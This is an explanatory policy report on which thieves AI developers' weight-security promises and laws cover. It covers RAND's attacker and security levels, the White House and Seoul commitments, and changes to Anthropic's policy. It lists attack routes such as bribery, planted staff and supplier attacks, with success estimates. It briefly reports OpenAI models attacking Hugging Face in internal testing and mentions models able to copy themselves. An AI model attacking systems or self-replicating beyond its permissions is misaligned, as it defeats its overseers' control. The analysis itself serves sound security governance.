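# Which attackers AI developers' policies and the law require them to defend against

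## AI model weights and the scale used to rank attackers

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, promise to protect those models from theft, and a few laws now require some protection as well. Defences that keep out a lone hacker may not stop a foreign intelligence service, so the protection a promise or law offers depends on which attackers it covers. Most commitments that name attackers cover criminals and other groups without government backing, but leave out most attackers who work for a state. Since 2023, companies and legislators have made different choices about which attackers to cover, and some have not specified any.

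### Why a stolen model stays stolen

The main thing a thief would take is the file containing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which encode its abilities. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the weights of the largest models already filled terabytes of storage. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a copy of the weights is cheap by comparison. It requires only the model's architecture, which is the structure into which the numbers fit, and computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

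The best evidence on what happens after a copy gets out comes from open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody can recall these weights after release, and people can study, modify and share them, and run them on their own machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes their spread across the web as irreversible. A stolen model might spread less, since a government that stole one would have reason to keep it to itself, but the developer still could not delete the copy from someone else's servers and may never learn that it is there. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time by 2024, citing press stories about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January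 2024.

A hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers and answers requests over the internet, has two kinds of safeguards. Some are separate from the weights, such as filters on requests and answers, account monitoring, and the ability to cut off a user. These run on the developer's computers, so they don't protect a stolen copy of the weights. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but a thief can remove them by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. Researchers have tried to make models that resist this kind of tampering, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes robust success as elusive so far. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary with the weights could strip the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. When users trick a hosted model into misbehaving,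 the developer can patch the weakness or close the account, but it can do neither with a stolen copy. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes a model that someone has copied out as entirely beyond the developer's control.

### RAND's list of attacks and classes of attacker

Most of the vocabulary that companies and governments use for this problem comes from the 2024 RAND report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning individual techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They sorted these into nine categories:

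- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines;
- compromising passwords and other credentials;
- undermining the system that controls access;
- bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the data;
- attacks specific to AI, such as planting flaws in machine-learning software;
- reaching data or networks that are hard to reach, for instance by wiretap;
- physical access, from a planted USB device to a military takeover;
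- attacks through suppliers;
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate.

RAND found evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of these attack methods in the real world. Strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. For example, excellent software security is of little use if an employee with access to the weights takes a bribe.

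RAND then divided attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each with rough limits on staff, time and money. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it.

| Class | People and time | Budget up to | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
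| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
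| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people of varied professions, one year, with state resources | $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

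The scale ranks operations rather than organisations, so one government can appear at several levels. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only a handful of operations. A poorly funded state programme might not rise above OC3. A policy that excludes "states" therefore covers a slightly different set of attackers from one that promises to stop everyone up to OC3, though people often treat the two as equivalent.

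OC3 also includes both criminal gangs outside the developer and senior researchers who work there. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap.

### How much the class of attacker matters

For each attack vector and class of attacker, RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only commonplace security. The scores run from 1 to 5, and each covers a range of 20 percentage points, from a chance of up to 20 per cent for a score of 1 to a chance above 80 per cent for a score of 5.

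An OC2 attacker has a 20–40 per cent chance of discovering and using a single zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. The chance is 60–80 per cent for an OC3 attacker and more than 80 per cent for an OC5 attacker. The chance of successful bribery rises more steeply, from at most 20 per cent for OC2 to 60–80 per cent for OC3 and more than 80 per cent for OC5. Getting digital access to an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the outside world, remains difficult further up the scale. The chance is at most 20 per cent for OC2, 20–40 per cent for OC3 and 60–80 per cent for OC5.

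RAND's scores differ most sharply between attacker levels for planting a job candidate inside the company. OC3 attackers received the lowest score, the same as amateurs, and OC5 attackers received the highest. RAND counts eight attack vectors that are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, though its published scores show nine if military takeover is included. A company that plans only for criminals has little reason to spend money defending against any of them.

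These scores are less precise than they look. "Success" here means a meaningful step towards the weights, not the whole theft. Each score also covers only one attempt. An attacker with a 20 per cent chance each time would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about two times in three. RAND called the scores a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, and its experts agreed far less about OC4 and OC5, the classes most relevant to the argument over state attackers, than about OC1 to OC3. RAND thought any bias probably ran towards underestimating the threat, since most advanced state operations never become public.

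The scores also date from 2024. RAND marked the AI-specific attacks as likely to change fast, and one of them, distillation, has. Distillation means training a new model on a stronger model's answers, which produces an imitation of the stronger model without a break-in. RAND gave OC4 attackers a 20–40 per cent chance of gaining anything useful this way. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI said China-based companies were using distillation against American frontier models. RAND's classes also measure attackers in people and months, which is less reliable now that software can do some of the attacking. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's own models carried out a cyberattack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face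 during internal testing in July 2026.

### The five security levels

RAND defined a matching level of defence, SL1 to SL5, for each class of attacker. A system at SL3, for example, can likely thwart OC3 operations. RAND claims less for SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. Each level also has a benchmark, which lists the measures RAND estimated to be the minimum. A measure against a given attack generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack, so defences against bribery start at SL3 and defences against planted employees at SL4.

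SL1 consists of ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and access logs. At SL2 the weights stay on servers and off laptops, and outsiders review the security. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND described as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme and gives fewer people access to the weights, which they can use only through a narrow software interface that makes copying hard.

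SL4 moves critical protections from software into hardware, for example by physically limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Because weight files are large, this limit slows theft. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to copy out. SL5 calls for a completely isolated network and protection equal to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unattainable. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design for data centres at that level.

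RAND offered the benchmarks as input to security teams' decisions, not as a substitute for them. It says they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The levels do not specify how much security any particular model needs. The experts also disagreed about the upper benchmarks. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

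Company policies have adopted RAND's security levels. Google's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends security "generally aligned with" a given RAND level, and specifies that this means RAND's goals and principles, not its concrete measures. This is consistent with RAND's intention that teams adapt the measures to their own systems. But it means that two companies with quite different defences could both correctly claim SL3, and outsiders have no checklist for verifying either claim. An attempt at a standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, did not appear until May 2026. It covers only the top level and uses the framework of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls.

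### Secrets that are not weights

Developers also have to protect what their researchers know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report of July 2026 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al.), applies the same five classes of attacker to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a more efficient way to train a model. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some can leak in one conversation. The report therefore expands the list of attack vectors to 44, including six new ones such as leaks by former employees and coaxing secrets out of staff. Experts rated several vectors as feasible even for OC1 amateurs, because they depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The report also adds five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5, to the existing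 levels for weights. A company may reasonably choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. The main defence is compartmentalisation, where each person sees only the part they need, and at ISL5 the measures extend to travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the computing power and engineers to use it. Like its predecessor, the 2026 framework is not a complete standard.

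### Five kinds of document and how far they bind

Promises and duties about attackers appear in five kinds of document, with very different legal force:

- A company framework is a developer's own policy, usually of the form "if a model can do X, we will apply protection Y". It is voluntary, and the company can rewrite it.
- A voluntary commitment to a government, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul, puts a company's reputation at stake but carries no legal penalty.
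- A statute binds every company within its scope, and authorities can penalise violations.
- A code of practice, in the European Union's sense, spells out how to meet duties in a statute. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the duties in the EU's AI Act apply either way, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, the date given in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report of that name.
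- A procurement rule binds only companies that want to sell to the government, through the terms of their contracts.

A security rule needs more than legal force to be effective. RAND researchers concluded from case studies of the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors that a working compliance regime needs capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. The categories also overlap, because a statute can order a company to publish a framework and then follow it, which makes the company's own choice of attackers part of what the law enforces.

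## Five ways a rule can say which attackers it covers

Two companies with identical defences can owe quite different things if one has promised to keep out "non-state attackers" and the other "operations up to OC3". There are five main ways to draw the boundary. Each of these invented promises uses one of them, though real documents often mix several:

- **Identity:** "We will protect the weights from non-state attackers."
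- **Capacity:** "We will protect the weights from operations up to OC3."
- **Gain:** "We will protect the weights from anyone whom the model would help to make a biological weapon."
- **Controls:** "We will encrypt stored weights, require a second person's approval before anyone copies them, and check the background of every employee with access."
- **General duty:** "We will take reasonable measures to protect the weights."

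### What outsiders can check

A promise that defines attackers by identity is easy to understand, since "non-state attackers" plainly includes gangs and activists and leaves out intelligence services. But it gives little idea of how strong the defences must be, because non-state attackers range from a teenager with a phishing kit to the best ransomware groups, and the developer decides which of them to plan for. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for the most capable models, requires each developer to list the attackers its security should stop. The list must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the developer decides who else is "expected". Identity is also hard to establish after a theft. State hackers hide their tracks, and a company that promised to stop only non-state attackers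 has a reason to blame a government, because it would then have kept its promise.

A promise to stop attackers of a given capacity is easier to test in advance, which is an advantage of policies that refer to RAND's levels, as Google's does. To check a promise about OC3, a developer could hire ten experienced professionals, give them several months and $1 million, and see whether they reach the weights. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a similar test by an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. Such tests leave out some attacks because hired testers cannot, for example, lawfully threaten an employee's family.

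It is also unclear what counts as passing. RAND defines SL3 as a system that "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that "likely" would need a probability to be fully quantitative. For example, ten independent attempts have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one theft if the defences stop 95 per cent of attempts, but are almost certain to produce one if the defences stop only 60 per cent.

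Under a gain promise, the developer has to estimate what a thief could do with the stolen model. It can give people a dangerous task, or a safe substitute, and compare the results of those who have the model with those who don't. The results depend on who takes part, because a model that teaches a trained virologist nothing may still help a novice. The developer therefore has to describe attackers by their skill at causing harm, whereas RAND's classes describe their skill at stealing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that grades individuals and groups on their abilities in AI and biology. The paper found no standard method for analysing attackers across both cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

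The developer also chooses which harms count. A stolen model might not help a government with its own biological weapons make another at all, but it might help that government a lot in hacking its neighbours. The European Commission's chapter contains a rule close to a gain test, but it applies to models instead of attackers. The rule exempts a model from the security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief has little to gain from an exempt model. As open-weight models improve, more models become exempt without anyone changing the rule.

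A list of controls is the easiest of the five to audit. An inspector can confirm that a company encrypts its stored weights and keeps records of approvals without judging who might attack. The European Commission's chapter pairs its attacker goal with such a list. Some items are specific, such as encryption with "at least 256-bit security" and a check at least every six months on who may access the weights. A developer can use other controls if they achieve the same objectives. But an inspector cannot tell from the list whether the controls are enough. RAND warned that an overly prescriptive framework may draw attention away from an organisation's specific needs, and that an organisation can follow an overly flexible one and remain insecure.

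It is also hard to infer from a list which attacker its drafters had in mind. The EU list includes measures that RAND places at three different levels: a separate guest network (SL2); 802.1x authentication, which checks devices joining the network (SL3); and, "as appropriate", confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it (SL4).

A general duty leaves nearly everything open until a regulator or court decides a case. Mentioning attackers does not necessarily narrow it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary of California's SB 53, describes a requirement that developers disclose how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties". That phrase covers every attacker but doesn't specify how strong an attacker the developer must plan for. General duties stay useful as attackers improve,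 since protection that was reasonable against the hackers of 2024 may not be reasonable now. However, a court or regulator may judge a company against its peers, in which case a company that leaves out state attackers will look reasonable if every other large developer does the same.

### Five hard cases

The table shows whether each invented promise covers theft of the weights by five attackers: an engineer acting because a foreign intelligence service has threatened her family, a criminal gang that sells the weights to a government, a group of ten people using an AI model that finds zero-days, a technician at the cloud company that hosts the weights, and a rival AI developer. The list of controls names no attacker, so for that list the table shows how much the controls would hinder each thief.

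| Thief | Identity: non-state | Capacity: up to OC3 | Gain: help with a biological weapon | List of controls | Reasonable measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced engineer | No, if the foreign service counts as the attacker | Yes, if she relies on her own access | No, if that state already has such weapons | Some obstacle | Unclear |
| Gang selling to a state | Yes, unless the state ordered the theft | Yes, if the gang is within OC3 | Depends whose gain counts | Some obstacle | Probably |
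| Ten people with AI | Yes | Depends how AI counts | Yes, unless their own AI helps as much | Little obstacle | Unclear |
| Cloud technician | Yes | Probably | Usually | Obstacle only for stored copies | Probably |
| Rival developer | Yes, unless it works for a state | Only within OC3's limits | No, if its own model is as capable | Some obstacle | Probably |

The engineer is stealing for a government but doesn't work for one, so the identity promise is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the thief or the instigator counts. One version of Anthropic's policy avoided the problem by explicitly excluding "state-compromised insiders". On RAND's scale, she starts in OC3, like other insiders. If the foreign service only makes threats and waits, the theft looks like any other insider's. If it also builds custom tools for her and coaches her past the monitoring, the operation could reach OC4. Requiring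 a second person's approval hinders her whatever her motive, but a background check at hiring would not have caught a threat made years later.

Whether the identity promise covers the gang depends on when the deal took place. A gang that steals first and finds a buyer later is an ordinary criminal group. If the government ordered the theft, the gang was working for a state and falls outside the promise, even though the developer faced the same attack. Outsiders may never learn whether the government ordered it. The sale doesn't affect a capacity promise, but it complicates a gain promise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief who lacks the resources to use a stolen insight might sell it to someone who has them, and the same could happen with weights. The gang could also sell to several buyers. A developer that considered only the gang's own skill in biology would underestimate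 the danger.

The cloud technician fits neither half of RAND's OC3 definition, which covers outside groups with "no preexisting access to the organization" and insiders within the organisation. The technician has access to the machines but works for another company. However, RAND treats suppliers as a route of attack, and its SL3 benchmark calls for supply chain security to match the developer's own, so a developer claiming SL3 should defend against the technician. The invented list of controls offers less protection against the technician. Encryption helps if the technician steals a disk, but not necessarily if the technician can read the weights from memory while the model is running, and the background checks apply only to the developer's own employees.

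Even the word "insider" doesn't settle who is covered. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes vendors, custodians and repair staff among its examples of insiders. Under that definition, a policy that excludes insiders could exclude much of a cloud company's staff. In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promises to resist "corporate espionage teams". *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these include teams at the companies that host Anthropic's weights, because a developer's security can be no better than that of its hosts. Commenters disagreed about whether the hosts' staff were insiders or outside suppliers.

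It is easy to tell whether a rule covers a rival developer if the rule defines attackers by identity, but harder if it defines them by capacity. RAND places industrial spies in OC3, but a company that spends billions on training models could put far more than an OC3 attacker's resources into stealing one. The gain promise leaves out a rival whose own model is just as capable, because the theft would not make the rival more dangerous. That makes sense if the aim is to protect the public rather than the developer's profits. But if the rival has poor security, someone else may then steal the weights from it.

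### Why identity and capacity come apart

A promise to defend against "non-state" attackers differs from a promise to defend against attackers "up to OC3". The two are easy to confuse because large teams of specialist hackers mostly work for governments, and because RAND gives its classes names such as "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats". RAND describes each name as only an intuitive example of who might belong in the class, and says that the definition supersedes it. The definition of OC3 covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" those of the ten-person team it describes.

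Which OC level the ten people with an AI model fall under depends on how one reads "comparable to". If only people and money count, they are in OC3. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the label in roughly this way. In one of its models of AI misuse, the attacker is a ransomware group of about ten people with around $1 million, and the paper places the group at approximately OC3. But if the comparison is about what the operation can achieve, a group whose software does the work of a hundred specialists is closer to OC4, and the capacity promise would no longer cover it.

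The identity promise covers a group however capable it becomes, so it gets harder to keep as AI makes small groups stronger. A capacity promise based on what attackers can achieve stays about as hard to keep, but it covers fewer criminals as more of them rise above OC3. Either promise, if a developer made it in 2024, could therefore mean something different today.

The group would still lack some of an intelligence agency's abilities. RAND's definition of OC4 includes state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications infrastructure, which an AI model that finds zero-days doesn't provide. The group might be as good as a state at breaking into software but no better than an amateur at recruiting insiders. RAND knew that it was combining funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure into a single scale, and advised readers to adapt their defences where a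 real threat differs from its class. A developer could make the same adjustment in its promise by covering "operations up to OC3, and any group that can find zero-days in our software".

Budgets can also mislead when the attacker is a state. RAND gives the example of a tool for running code remotely through the Chrome browser, which by one estimate costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A gang may have to pay that for a single operation, but a state that already has the tool can use it repeatedly at little extra cost. Counting only what the state spends on one theft would place the operation too low on the scale. RAND's definitions allow for this by counting existing infrastructure as well as money, but an outsider is unlikely to know what an intelligence agency already has.

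### Stopping a theft, raising its cost and detecting it

The word "protect" is ambiguous. A developer that says it will protect its model's weights might mean it will stop an attacker from getting them. It might mean only that it will make the theft slower, riskier or more expensive, while accepting that a determined attacker could succeed. Or it might mean it will detect the theft, possibly after the weights are gone.

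Raising the cost of theft works best against attackers who steal for profit. A gang that expects to sell a model for $5 million has no reason to spend $10 million stealing it. A government that wants the model for itself will instead compare the cost of stealing it with the cost of building one. An OC4 operation costs up to $10 million, about an eighth of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4. Even if a developer made such an operation five times as expensive, theft would still be cheaper than training.

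A defense can also make an attack take longer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checks on the model's output that would lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. A patient attacker could wait out the delay, but the developer would have more time to notice the theft. If copying the weights takes three months and an alarm goes off in the first week, the developer can still stop it.

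Detecting a theft after the weights have been copied cannot bring them back, but it lets the developer close the security gap, warn the government and prepare for misuse that it can no longer monitor. *California SB 53* (2025) includes some thefts of weights in its definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report. This duty applies whoever the thief is, but it does not require the developer to prevent the theft. Developers can also report only the thefts they discover, and according to RAND, most advanced persistent threats (skilled, usually state-linked attackers who hide inside a target's systems) go undiscovered for years.

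The three kinds of promise need different tests. To test whether it can stop an attacker, a developer can hire a team to try to reach the weights. The hours and money the team needed give an estimate of what an attacker would need. To test detection, the developer can copy out a dummy file the size of the weights and time how long the alarm takes to go off.

A policy could also promise different things for different attackers: "We will stop OC3 operations, slow OC4 operations enough to interrupt them, and detect OC5 operations within a month." Outsiders would learn more from this than from a policy that declares states out of scope, which leaves unclear how much defences built against criminals would also hinder a state. The OC5 promise would be the hardest to verify, because a month without an alarm could mean that nobody attacked or that the developer missed an attack.

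## Security promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

AI companies' first joint promises to governments about model weights combine a few controls with a general duty. The promises mention insiders but don't identify any outside attacker or specify how capable an attacker the defences must stop.

### The White House clause

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven American companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The third, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for model weights that are proprietary and unreleased. Each company agreed to treat these weights as core intellectual property and to take three measures:

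- limit access to people whose jobs require it;
- run a "robust insider threat detection program";
- keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

The first two measures mainly concern people inside the company. Only "cybersecurity" covers outside attackers, and each company decides what counts as "appropriately secure". The document's introduction mentions national security, so its drafters may well have had foreign governments in mind, but the clause doesn't require a company to plan for them.

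The clause's only standard is that the insider programme must be consistent with how the company protects its most valuable trade secrets. A company that protects its trade secrets poorly therefore has to do little to comply. Even a careful company has reason to spend no more on protecting a trade secret than it would lose if the secret got out, but much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people.

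The stated aim is to "reduce the risk of unsanctioned release", which is a promise to make theft harder, not to prevent it. The wording also describes a public leak, like that of a Meta model four months earlier, better than theft by a government that keeps the copy to itself.

The July text leaves unclear which models the clause covers. It applies only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. If "current" means July 2023, the clause covers almost every leading model since. If the frontier advances as companies release better models, the clause covers only models more powerful than any already released, and a company's duty could lapse when a competitor releases a stronger one. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for companies that signed in September, kept the security clause but compared models with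 the signatory's own most advanced model instead. This extended the clause to companies behind the frontier, though read literally it covers only their next model, not their current best one.

No arrangement existed for checking whether the companies kept these commitments. PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials described the commitments as a "bridge to government action".

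### Thresholds, from London to Seoul

The White House clause sets the same standard for every model it covers, however dangerous. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published before the AI Safety Summit the UK hosted in November 2023, instead recommended that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each threshold, and be prepared to pause if those protections are not in place. A company that follows this approach can require stronger security for a model that could help someone build a weapon than for one that couldn't.

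This approach became the core of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed, nine of which had already signed the White House commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI policy documents, repeats the White House clause almost word for word in a list of current best practices, but drops the three measures and the trade-secret standard. A second passage gives "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as an example of a protection that companies might use. Neither passage specifies which attackers the controls must withstand. The text mentions governments only as partners that may test models, advise on thresholds and receive confidential information, not as possible thieves.

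The Seoul commitments went much further than the White House ones in other respects. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below the thresholds. The commitments also cover models that match the most advanced ones, not only those that exceed them.

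A company that takes the Seoul thresholds seriously will find it hard to avoid defining the attacker, although the text doesn't require it to. If the company decides that helping a novice make a biological weapon would be an intolerable risk, and then trains a model that can do so, it has to judge who might steal the model and how likely that is, because filters and account bans don't prevent misuse of a stolen copy. It might reasonably conclude that its defences would stop a criminal gang but not an intelligence agency. It could then strengthen the defences, hold back the model, or argue that theft by an intelligence agency adds little to this risk, perhaps because the state behind it already has such weapons. The Seoul text permits the last option because each company sets its own thresholds.

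A few companies had started writing such frameworks before Seoul, where many promised to do so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, dates the first to September 2023. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then. The eight signatories not on METR's list included IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung.

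Eleven of the 12 frameworks covered the security of weights. The exception was the framework from Naver, a South Korean internet company. In the versions METR compared, Anthropic's framework listed groups of attackers, Google DeepMind's referred to RAND's security levels, and OpenAI's listed security practices.

Signatories may withhold details of their defences from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They should still share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments.

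### Who signed

The Washington Times (2024) reported Apple's late addition to the White House list, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the four later additions to the Seoul list. The table also includes Chinese commitments from December 2024.

| Commitments | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| White House | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
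| White House | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| White House | July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul | May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |
| Seoul | February 2025 | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |
| China's AI Industry Alliance | December 2024 | 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu |

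The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found strong similarities between the Chinese and Seoul commitments, such as promises to test models for severe threats and to be open about their limitations. The similarity doesn't extend to theft, because the English text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) doesn't mention model weights, insiders or any type of attacker.

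Its security measures protect data and infrastructure. Companies promise to detect data poisoning (the planting of corrupt examples in training data), encrypt operational data, restrict access to business secrets and user data, and run regular penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in. A company could count its weights as a business secret, but it doesn't have to. Weight theft is also less of a concern for signatories such as DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its main models.

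Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, also signed the Seoul commitments and so promised to protect unreleased weights. None of the three was on METR's list of companies with published frameworks.

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports.

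The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments. It had three indicators, matching the three measures in the White House clause, and few companies earned any of them:

| Indicator | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
| Secure environment for the weights | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
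| Insider threat detection programme | Anthropic |
| Access only for staff who need it | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17 per cent in its abstract and 23 per cent in its results. The higher figure includes Palantir, a data-analysis company, with all three points, which it received by default because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. The lower figure counts Palantir as zero. Leaving Palantir out gives 18 per cent, or eight of a possible 45 points.

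Insiders are the only kind of attacker that the White House clause names, yet seventeen months after the first companies signed, only one developer had published evidence of a programme to detect them. A company that did not score this point may still have had a programme. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they had done, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

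The scores also depend heavily on wording. Anthropic lost the point for access controls because its policy described them in general, not for model weights specifically. Meta got no point for saying it intended to set up an insider-threat programme. Because there are only three indicators, one sentence in a company's documents can change its score by 33 percentage points.

Some of the zeros are also less damning than they look, because the researchers scored each company on its flagship model, and anyone could download the weights of the ones from Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI. The White House clause covers only unreleased weights. These companies may well have had unreleased models that needed protection, but there was little reason to expect documents about Llama 3.3 or Stable Diffusion 3.5 to describe it. The researchers themselves criticise the White House for giving the same commitments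 to companies with very different businesses, including some that mostly don't develop models.

A high score would not show which attackers a company could stop, either. The indicators record whether a company has described a measure, not how well it works, and the White House clause did not specify a class of attacker for the researchers to test against. A company could therefore earn all three points with defences that a competent criminal group would get through.

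### Where the commitments stand in late 2026

Both sets of commitments remain voluntary. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but according to Wang and colleagues, this did not undo the companies' commitments. The administration that collected them has left office, and the White House texts are now on an archived website that is no longer updated.

The White House commitments may also have expired by their own terms. The companies intended them to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both deal with the security of weights, so a company could argue that the commitments have ended. But the text doesn't specify whether a state or foreign law counts, or who decides. Whether they have expired matters most for signatories too small for those laws to cover, since the 2023 promise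 may be their only one.

The Seoul commitments have no end date. The UK government's official page for them, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last changed in February 2025, when the four new signatories joined. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain why in public. A company that gives its reasons can therefore remove a group of attackers from its framework without breaking its Seoul promise.

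## Anthropic's exclusion of state programmes and compromised insiders

Anthropic has twice narrowed the range of attackers its framework covers since the Seoul summit, giving reasons both times. In October 2024 it dropped a promise to make stealing its model weights expensive for governments. In May 2025 it stopped promising to defend against the employees with the best access to those weights, eight days before it first applied the security standard to a model.

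### Version 1.0: making theft expensive for states

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI safety levels" (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed its Claude 2 model at ASL-2, which required security only against opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would strengthen its security until non-state attackers were "unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and states could not steal them "without significant expense".

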